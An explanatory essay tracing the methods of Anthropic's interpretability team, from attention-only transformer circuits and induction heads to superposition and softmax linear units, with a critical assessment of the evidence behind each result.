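# How Anthropic's interpretability team changed its methods, from transformer circuits to attribution graphs

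## The team, its subject and the terms needed

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it arrives at its output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has had a team in this field since 2021. For most of that time the team followed one long-term agenda, which team member Jack Lindsey (2026) described in *Interpretability team priorities update* as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey added that over the previous year the team's priorities had moved substantially towards research likely to help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

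The team kept this agenda much longer than it kept any one method. It first analysed very small models from their weights. It then studied why single neurons in language models are so hard to interpret, and trained auxiliary networks to find more meaningful units in Claude's activations. From 2025 it used such units to trace how a model produces its answer to a particular prompt, and in 2026 it published methods that describe a model's internal states in words.

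Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. Someone who has only the compiled file can run it and inspect every byte, but the file usually lacks the names and comments that explain what each part does. In Olah's comparison, a neural network's parameters are the compiled file, and its architecture is the machine that runs it.

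### From a prompt to a prediction

The models are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) examined models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A leading space can change how a word is divided. In the paper's example, " Ralph" is one token, while "Ralph" without the space splits into "R" and "alph".

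Take the prompt "keep the wolves at", and suppose that each word is one token. A good prediction is "bay".

An embedding matrix first converts each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum. Every later layer takes its input from the sum and adds its output back, so that information stays there unless some other layer cancels it. Layers come in pairs, or blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). If x is the vector at one position, a block does this:

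- attention: x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + … , where each h is the output of one attention head
- MLP: x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Real transformers also rescale the vector before each layer. Elhage and colleagues left this step out because most of it can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the position of "at", a head computes a query vector, and at every position so far it computes a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head averages the value vectors using these fractions as weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "at". In the example, a head whose pattern falls mostly on "keep" can bring information about "keep" to the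 end of the prompt, where it raises the score of "bay". Elhage and colleagues use "keep … at bay" as an example of a pattern that a single head can learn. Without attention, the model would have to predict the next word from "at" alone. One word is sometimes enough ("Barack" makes "Obama" likely), but "at" is not enough to predict "bay".

The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a list of numbers, called neurons. It then puts each number through a nonlinear function that flattens most negative values to nearly zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the residual stream. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. According to Elhage and colleagues, MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

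After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the token "at" into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, say "bay", appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token.

The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every prompt. The vectors and neuron values that the model computes from a prompt are its activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. Researchers who have the model can print out every weight and activation, but finding out what any of them mean is hard.

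### The Distill Circuits thread

The team's vocabulary comes from earlier work on image models. In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* to study a vision network one neuron and one weight at a time, much as early microscopists studied cells. They worked at OpenAI and studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one by one. Distill, an online journal, published the project as a "thread" of short articles with commentary until April 2021.

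Olah and colleagues opened with three claims about features, circuits and universality. They called the claims speculative but justified making them by pointing to Theodor Schwann's founding statement of cell theory in 1839, which also had three parts and was useful even though the third was badly wrong.

**Features** are, on the first claim, the basic units of a neural network, and they correspond to directions. A layer's activations form a vector a. Choose a direction d in the same space, and the dot product a · d is a number that rises and falls with the input. If it rises when, and only when, the input has some property that a person can name, d represents a feature. A single neuron is the simplest case, with a one in one place of d and zeros everywhere else. (The team has changed its definition of a feature more than once since then, though the link with directions mostly stayed.)

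The main example was a family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation. Many researchers at the time doubted that such neurons detected anything beyond texture. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. For example, they generated images to excite each neuron as much as possible and got curves. They also drew synthetic curves and found that the neurons responded at the expected angles. When they rotated an image, one neuron stopped responding as the next in the family became active. They conceded that the neurons might rarely respond to something else too, but this is much stronger evidence than a plausible label for a few pictures.

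A **circuit** is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, InceptionV1 has a car detector whose incoming weights favour windows at the top of an image patch and wheels at the bottom. The weights into a curve detector are positive for earlier curve detectors of similar orientation, laid out along the curve, and negative for those of opposing orientation. Such claims are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, or even build a substitute. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), a later article in the thread, the researchers built artificial curve neurons from scratch that approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

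**Universality** is the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine texture in four well-known vision architectures, but they called this evidence anecdotal. If the claim is false and every network has its own features, researchers have to start again with each new model.

The main obstacle, polysemantic neurons, was already visible in InceptionV1. These neurons respond to several unrelated properties of the input. The standard example responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. The problem looked worse in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*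 cites a test in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, about 1.7%. The best-known explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

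In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, second author of *Zoom In* and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew his earlier reading of the cat-and-car neuron, part of the original evidence for polysemanticity, and concluded that it detects a V shape. He also reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which roughly 90% of the units he counted had one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions, which ranged from near-euphoria to the view of some interpretability researchers that the work was fine but not revolutionary. He warned against treating 1.7% and 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The audits are so far only Cammarata's own, so they don't settle how common polysemantic neurons are, but his new reading makes the cat-and-car neuron a weaker example than it was for six years. Whether or not he is right, Anthropic's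 team chose several of its methods because it took polysemanticity to be real and widespread.

### The start at Anthropic

By late 2021 Olah was at Anthropic and Distill had stopped publishing, so he and his colleagues set up their own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. It opens with the question of whether transformer language models can be reverse engineered "into human-understandable computer programs", and cites the Distill thread as its inspiration. They posted exercises and informal talks on 17 December 2021. On 22 December they published the first paper, by Elhage and colleagues, and a description of Garcon, the team's software for inspecting the insides of large models.

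The image work did not transfer directly. InceptionV1 has nothing like an attention head, and Elhage and colleagues had much more trouble with the neurons of language models than with those of vision models. So they began with transformers of at most two layers and left out the MLP layers, an omission they acknowledged as a major weakness.

### Four questions for comparing the methods

Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their field had no consensus on what its objects of study were, which methods to use or how to judge a result. Anthropic's team has since answered these questions in several different ways, and its methods are easiest to compare on four points:

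- What unit do the researchers analyse?
- In which model?
- With what tool?
- What counts as success?

RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the website's news feed, supplies the dates and short descriptions for 2022 to 2025. Two further sources cover 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present their own method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and The Decoder's press article *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* covers the Jacobian lens. The autoencoders, crosscoders and transcoders in the tool column are auxiliary networks that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying.

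| Date | Unit | Model | Tool | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2020 to Apr 2021 (Distill thread) | Neurons and the weights between them | InceptionV1 | Images that excite a neuron; inspection of weights | Correct predictions about edited or rebuilt circuits |
| Dec 2021 | Attention heads and the paths through them | Transformers with up to two layers and no MLPs | Multiplying out the weight matrices | An algorithm, found in the weights, that matches behaviour |
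| Jun 2022 | Neurons | Transformers with a new activation function | Changing the architecture before training | More neurons that match concepts people understand |
| Sep 2022 | Features | Small networks trained on synthetic data | Features that the researchers define in advance | A full account of how polysemanticity arises |
| Oct 2023 | Features | A one-layer transformer | Sparse autoencoder | Many features that people can interpret |
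| May 2024 | Features | Claude 3 Sonnet | Sparse autoencoder, scaled up | Interpretable features in a production model, some relevant to safety |
| Oct 2024 | Features shared between layers | Language models | Sparse crosscoder | Consistent features across layers, and even across models |
| Mar 2025 | Features and their connections on one prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku, among others | Cross-layer transcoder and attribution graph | A traceable series of steps from prompt to response |
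| May 2026 | Whole activation vectors | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Natural language autoencoder | Text from which the activation can be rebuilt, and which helps in audits |
| Jul 2026 | Activation patterns linked to words | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jacobian lens | Swapping a pattern changes the answer to match |

The last column needs the most careful reading, because two methods can both succeed by their own standards without being equally well supported. A prediction about an edited circuit is either right or wrong, but whether something counts as "interpretable" depends on who is judging and how hard they look for exceptions.

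Another problem is that most of the record consists of papers and notes that the team wrote about its own work and published on its own site. Some are careful documents, and others are deliberately rough. The 2021 paper now carries a correction in which Olah explains that a software bug had distorted one diagram and hidden some of the interaction between attention heads. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), by contrast, report an improvement to the Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*, a monthly bulletin in which the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

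## 2021 to early 2022: reading attention-only models from their weights

In an attention-only transformer, nearly every step between the input tokens and the output logits is a matrix multiplication, and Elhage and colleagues built their method on this fact. Applying two matrices to a vector in sequence has the same effect as applying their product, a single matrix that a researcher can inspect without running the model. The softmax that turns attention scores into fractions is not a matrix multiplication, so the method analyses where a head attends separately from what it copies.

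The residual stream lets this work across layers. Suppose an early layer multiplies a vector y by an output matrix, W₁, and adds the result to the stream. When a later layer multiplies the contents of the stream by its input matrix, W₂, the result includes the term W₂W₁y. Elhage and colleagues called the product W₂W₁ a set of virtual weights. It shows how strongly the later layer responds to the earlier layer's output, even if many other layers lie between them.

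They preferred these products to the residual stream itself, partly because the stream's coordinates have no particular meaning. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix to match would give a model with identical behaviour. The stream also carries the outputs of far more neurons than it has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 25 MLP layers have added their outputs, each with four neurons per stream dimension, for a total of 100 neurons per dimension.

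### Two matrices for each head

An attention head has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O, for queries, keys, values and output. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at the current position (the destination) and xⱼ the stream at some position the head can attend to (the source). Then:

- the attention score is (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ), which equals xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ
- the head adds Σⱼ A(i,j) · OVxⱼ to the stream at i, where A(i,j) is the fraction of attention that goes from i to j

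The four matrices always occur in two pairs. The product QᵀK is the **QK circuit**, which determines where the head attends. The product OV is the **OV circuit**, which determines what the head copies from a source and how that changes the destination. Running a model with these products would be inefficient because they are much bigger than their factors. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues used, the residual stream had 768 dimensions and each head had 64.

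Separating the two circuits lets a researcher run the model once, save every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, ignoring the rescaling before each layer. The team's 2025 attribution graphs freeze attention patterns in the same way.

### Expanding a one-layer model into paths

E is the embedding matrix, U is the unembedding matrix, and tᵢ is the token at position i, encoded as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A model with no layers computes UEtᵢ and can at best learn bigram statistics, which describe how often one token follows another.

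Adding one attention layer gives

logits at i = U (Etᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i,j) · OVₕEtⱼ)

where h runs over the heads. Multiplying out the bracket gives

logits at i = UE tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i,j) · (U OVₕ E) tⱼ

This is the path expansion. Its first term is the direct path from the current token to the logits, which again holds bigram statistics. Each remaining term is a path through one head. The attention fractions expand too, since before the softmax they are tᵢᵀ(EᵀQKₕE)tⱼ, where QKₕ is the QK circuit of head h.

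Both bracketed matrices now have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so each entry relates two tokens. An entry of the expanded QK matrix shows how much a destination token attends to a source token. An entry of the expanded OV matrix shows how much a source token, once the head attends to it, raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token. Together, a QK entry and an OV entry with the same source token describe a skip-trigram, a pattern of the form [source] … [destination][next].

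"Keep … at bay" is one of these skip-trigrams. One head has a large entry for "at" and "keep" in its QK matrix and a large entry for "keep" and "bay" in its OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues found many others by searching for the largest entries. Some look odd because of how the tokenizer splits words. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text, "nes" becomes more likely after "K", as in "Knesset". A few heads seemed partly devoted to words that the tokenizer splits when no space precedes them. At "R", they attend back to " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely.

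The expansion also predicts a specific kind of mistake. The OV circuit has no access to the destination token, so a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues saw such errors often. The errors are trivial, but I know of few clearer cases in this literature where a model's weights explain a specific failure.

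Most heads mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's logit. To detect copying automatically, the researchers computed the eigenvalues of U OVₕ E. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in one model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. This is good evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits.

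Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of these models to that of someone who looks at the weights of a giant linear regression. No part of the algorithm remains mysterious, but it is too large for anyone to hold in their head. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single expanded OV matrix has 2.5 billion entries.

### How two heads form an induction head

In a two-layer model, a second-layer head can use the output of a first-layer head as input, which Elhage and colleagues called composition. They named three types, Q-, K- and V-composition, according to whether the first head's output enters the second head's queries, keys or values. In V-composition, the two heads copy information in sequence. The researchers measured its contribution by cutting these chains while keeping attention patterns fixed. They found that V-composition hardly mattered in their model, but K-composition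 mattered a great deal.

Take the sequence A B … A, where the model has reached the second A and must predict what follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head acts at the position of B. It attends one step back, to the first A, and adds a vector to the stream at B that amounts to "the token before this one was A".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query at the second A. The query encodes the current token, A.
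3. The same head computes a key at every position. At B, the key encodes the information from step 1, so it matches the query, and the head attends to B.
4. The head's OV circuit copies. It raises the logit of B, and the model predicts that B will come next, as it did before.

If A has not occurred before, the head attends to the start of the text and adds almost nothing. A one-layer model cannot do any of this because its attention score depends only on the token attending and the token it attends to, so nothing at B's position would indicate that A came just before.

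In the expanded equations, the crucial part of the score between positions i and j is

tᵢᵀ (Eᵀ · QK of the induction head · OV of the previous-token head · E) tⱼ₋₁

which compares the current token with the token *before* the source. The hypothesis therefore makes two predictions about the weights. The matrix in brackets should match like with like, and the induction head's OV circuit should copy. Elhage and colleagues checked both with eigenvalues, and all the induction heads landed in the corner of the plot where both sets were almost wholly positive. They worried that this was circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their large K-composition. But a large product can just as well have negative eigenvalues, so the check had something to find out.

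They also tested the heads on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics from training could not help them predict a random sequence. I find this evidence the most convincing because it distinguishes a general rule from a long list of memorised pairs. The software bug in the 2021 composition diagram doesn't overturn this result. The corrected diagram confirms the role of the previous-token head and shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

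The team's next paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), includes comments from two outside researchers who had looked for the same heads. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found them reliably in two-layer attention-only models. He replaced their real attention patterns with idealised ones and measured how much of the performance lost by removing each head this recovered. For the previous-token head, perfect one-step-back attention recovered 99%. For the induction head, the simple A B … A rule recovered about 65%, and a version that also matched two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

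Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found heads with the same behaviour in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The circuit behind it may differ, though, because Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which an earlier head retrieves the *position* of the previous A and the induction head attends to the position after it.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

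Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and people can use this to teach a model a task by putting examples in the prompt. Both are called in-context learning. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size, though they called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) could no longer argue mainly from weights, because the larger models it studied had MLP layers. The paper defines an induction head by its behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The paper measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Loss is the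 negative logarithm, in nats, of the probability the model gave the correct token.

The study covered 34 models, with one training run for each:

- small attention-only models of one to six layers
- small models of the same depths with MLP layers
- "full-scale" models from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion
- small models with a modified attention mechanism, called smeared keys

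Anthropic's researchers had 200 snapshots of each small model from different points in training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one.

Every model with more than one layer went through a phase change during training, when in-context learning improved abruptly. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was below 0.15 nats, then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th token, on a geometric average. Olsson and colleagues place the change between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, though their description of the small models gives roughly 1 to 3 billion. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

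The researchers also used the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* to see which predictions changed. After the phase change, a model was better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It was worse at finishing the first "Mrs Potter", an error an induction head should cause, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Still, a third change could have caused both, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged. Perhaps models learn at this point to compose layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once. The researchers added that a coincidence in time is weaker evidence with 15 snapshots than with 200.

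**Changing the architecture.** The smeared-key models were their attempt to intervene. Each head received one trainable number s between 0 and 1, and its key at position j became

s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

In a smeared-key model, the key can carry information about the preceding token without help from another head, so a single layer suffices for induction. If induction heads drive the phase change, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through it. They did, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. This shows that induction is enough to produce the phase change in a small model. Other mechanisms could also contribute in large models, which the experiment didn't test because the researchers built smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

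The best causal evidence comes from ablation, which means deleting one head's output and measuring the effect. The researchers ran more than 50,000 ablations. They kept all attention patterns fixed from the intact model, so the measured effect of deleting a previous-token head excludes its role in helping an induction head attend. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Deleting most other heads raised the in-context learning score, apparently because in-context learning then accounted for tokens that the model would otherwise have predicted without it.

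Ablation is easy to interpret in attention-only models because the logits are nearly a sum of one term per head plus the direct path, and the direct path has no access to earlier tokens. With MLP layers, the terms interact. Deleting a head may disrupt neurons that have little to do with its normal function, or another head may compensate for the loss. Olsson and colleagues therefore called their ablation results for small MLP models only suggestive evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. In their six-layer MLP model, removing one induction head even had the opposite effect, which they could not explain. They had no ablations for the full-scale models, where the compute needed for a complete set grows faster than the model does.

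The researchers picked three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that had passed the random-token test and looked at what else they did. The first copied text literally. The second attended to the corresponding next word in an English sentence while the model processed the French or German version. The third handled an artificial task in which lines such as "June grape" or "blue pear" were labelled with a number for their category (month and animal, month and fruit, colour and animal, or colour and fruit). It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. The translation head scored only 0.20 on copying, compared with 0.89 for the literal copier. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than repeat text, but they don't show how often, because the researchers selected the three heads.

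The last two arguments are inferences from the rest. The mechanism matches a pattern and copies what followed, so it could work on abstract properties as well as on tokens. The curves for small and large models look alike, so the simplest guess is that they have the same cause. But larger models have more heads available, and other kinds of composition could form in them at the same time.

Olsson and colleagues graded the overall strength of their evidence as follows:

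| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

I think the grades are fair for in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues measured it, by comparing a model's loss at tokens 50 and 500, but that measure is a problem. After the phase change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model score nearly the same, even though large models are much better at using a prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, which the measure leaves out. They suggested that each further gain is harder for a large model because it starts from a lower loss, but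 acknowledged that the near-constant score was still strange. So even a complete explanation of this score might omit much of what people mean by learning a task from examples.

Later research by others supports the existence of induction heads more than it supports the broad hypothesis. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues accepted that the evidence for induction heads is robust, but called their arrival alongside the phase change an "interesting coincidence" and wrote that relatively little was known about how they emerge. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained transformers on artificial sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. The models first predicted from the frequency of single symbols, then switched rapidly to a form of induction, and the simpler solution seems to have delayed the better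 one. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), models had to infer a task from examples, which is closer to the popular sense of in-context learning. They went through several phases, with a different circuit emerging in each. A single abrupt change caused by a single mechanism may therefore be specific to copying tasks.

Anthropic's team returned to in-context learning in the September 2025 *Circuits Updates*, in a short note by Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee. They compared the features active when a model processes the same text in English and in French, and measured overlap as the number active in both divided by the number active in either. The overlap grew with the length of the text. This could have been an artefact of stray activations, so they compared only the first sentences of paired paragraphs, then only the last. The last sentences overlapped more. When the English and French texts were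 unrelated, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Jermyn and Gurnee took this as evidence that the model has a richer understanding later in a text.

The 2025 note does not mention induction heads, so it can't settle whether the 2022 hypothesis is right, but it does show how much the team's questions had changed. In 2022 the researchers asked which heads lower the loss on later tokens, whereas in 2025 they asked how the model's representation of the text changes as the text gets longer. The newer approach has not yet revealed a mechanism.

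### Where the multiplication stops

Adding an MLP layer to the one-layer model makes the expansion fail at the neurons. Suppose, as a simplification, that a neuron outputs zero for a negative input and otherwise passes its input on unchanged. If one path contributes +3 to the neuron and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1. Alone, the two paths would produce 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Because the neuron's output is no longer the sum of the paths' separate outputs, researchers can no longer read a product of matrices from token to logit.

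The method still works for a neuron's inputs and outputs. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues could multiply the weights to find which tokens excite each neuron, directly or through each head, and which logits the neuron then raises. To understand the neuron itself, they would have to find out what it represents, as the Distill researchers did with InceptionV1. They had reason to be optimistic, because the nonlinear function should encourage features to line up with single neurons, and an MLP layer has many neurons available. But they found it very hard to form hypotheses about most neurons. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

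The major weakness Elhage and colleagues acknowledged was that their method could not explain MLP layers. This also limits how much of attention it can explain, since many heads in a normal transformer take input from MLP layers or feed into them. They therefore estimated that they could understand less than a third of a model's parameters without understanding the MLP layers.

Even without MLPs, deeper models would have been hard to analyze this way because the number of paths from token to logits grows exponentially with depth. With 12 heads per layer, a one-layer model has 13 paths, a two-layer model has 169, and each further layer multiplies the number by 13. The two-layer analysis was manageable because most of those paths turned out not to matter, but researchers could not assume the same of a 40-layer model.

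In a comment added to the paper in February 2023, Olah still named the MLP layers as its biggest weakness and recalled that the team had suspected superposition was the cause. In the July 2025 *Circuits Updates*, he explained that the team had no way to extract features from superposition when it wrote the framework, so it used eigenvalues to describe what it would now describe with features.

His restatement is short. Let X be a feature for some property of a token, prev(X) a feature for "the previous token had X", and say(X) a feature that makes the model produce something with X. Then:

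- a copying head's OV circuit turns X into say(X)
- a previous-token head's OV circuit turns X into prev(X)
- an induction head's OV circuit also turns X into say(X), while its QK circuit matches a query with X to a key with prev(X)

This also explains why the eigenvalue tests worked. In a small model, a token's embedding is roughly a feature X, and the matching row of the unembedding is roughly say(X). Multiplying a copying head's OV circuit by the embedding and unembedding matrices should give a matrix whose large entries are on the diagonal, and such a matrix has positive eigenvalues. The tokens served as substitutes for features that the team could not yet find, which works best in small models.

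Olah kept the division into QK and OV circuits and changed only the units they act on. He offered no new experiment. In the same month, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) used features to explain why heads attend where they do.

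## 2022 to 2023: superposition, and the attempt to design it away

In June 2022 the team returned to the MLP neurons, which had stopped its weight analysis, and tried to make them easier to understand by changing the models' architecture. Anthropic trains its own models, so its researchers can redesign them as well as reverse engineer them, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues pointed out in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). If two architectures predict text equally well but only one has neurons that people can understand, a company could train that one.

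Olah explained in his note on interpretable bases that a weight between two neurons means little until someone knows what the neurons represent, just as a line of code such as y = x + 5 means little to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. The team had avoided this problem in attention-only models, but could not avoid it in models with MLP layers.

### Why a feature might or might not have its own neuron

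A basis is a choice of coordinate axes for a space. In theory the residual stream's axes are arbitrary, as the team had pointed out in its 2021 framework, but an MLP layer's are not, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The team calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes its axes special, and usually keeps the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis.

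A privileged basis makes it plausible that features line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated evidence that the stream's axes have special significance in trained models, although in theory they should not. They provisionally attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalises its updates one coordinate at a time. The post *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* uses a thought experiment to explain how Adam differs from plain stochastic gradient descent. If a network's parameter space is rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, whereas Adam gives a different one.

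The superposition hypothesis may explain why features don't always line up with neurons. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A layer could therefore use nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has neurons. When one feature is active, others would then appear slightly active too, which the team calls interference. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two features that interfere will rarely be present at the same time. On this hypothesis, a layer is a noisy, compressed version of a much larger layer in which every feature has its own neuron.

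Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, is one hypothesis that would explain it. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If a layer of two neurons stores two features along diagonal directions, both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has as many dimensions as features. The team later encountered a different version of this distinction when it tried to design polysemanticity away.

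### Softmax linear units

The standard activation function in the team's models, GeLU, is approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x), where the sigmoid turns a number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Each neuron's output depends only on its own input. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the layer's neurons, which makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

Here x is the whole vector of inputs, and * multiplies it entry by entry. The paper's examples, with rounded results, show the effect:

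- SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)
- SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)
- SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

Large entries suppress small ones. A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favour giving each feature its own neuron.

SoLU seemed to make neurons more interpretable, but it made the models worse. A model with SoLU alone performed like a standard model 30 to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. The researchers fixed this by following SoLU with a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. With this addition, SoLU models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like standard models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. They did somewhat better at arithmetic and somewhat worse on TriviaQA,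 a test of factual knowledge.

To measure interpretability, the researchers took 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from its standard counterpart at each of five sizes, then mixed them so evaluators couldn't tell which model a neuron came from. The evaluators, who were some of the paper's authors, usually saw about 20 text snippets on which a neuron fired strongly. They had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

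In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each model, that is a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise, but they weren't sure. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm and no SoLU, and it scored about halfway between the other two, so part of the gain may not come from the softmax.

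The neurons that passed gave the team its first real view into language-model MLP layers. One neuron in a one-layer model fired on base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Its output weights raised the logits of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words, which independently confirmed the label. In larger models the researchers found a rough division by depth:

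- Early neurons often reassembled words from tokens or distinguished uses of the same token. Three separate neurons responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.
- Middle neurons were more abstract. One responded to numbers only when they counted people.
- Late neurons turned words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely, which helps to spell "stragglers".

The researchers also noticed that a neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model sometimes corresponded to several neurons in a larger one, each for a particular hexadecimal character. They called this neuron splitting. They made these observations informally, without a systematic comparison with standard models, so the observations show what SoLU helped the team find but not how common it was.

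### What the LayerNorm let back in

The repair that restored performance also weakened the case for the method. LayerNorm cancels any overall scaling of its input. If SoLU shrinks a whole vector because its features are spread over many neurons, LayerNorm enlarges it again. In fact the denominator of the softmax drops out altogether:

LN(x * softmax(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))

The researchers tried to interpret the activations before the LayerNorm, but the rest of the model received the activations after it, so part of the suppression they saw had no effect on the model's behaviour. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models had two tiers of features. Some had their own neurons, and others were hidden in small activations that LayerNorm amplified when no feature of the first kind was present.

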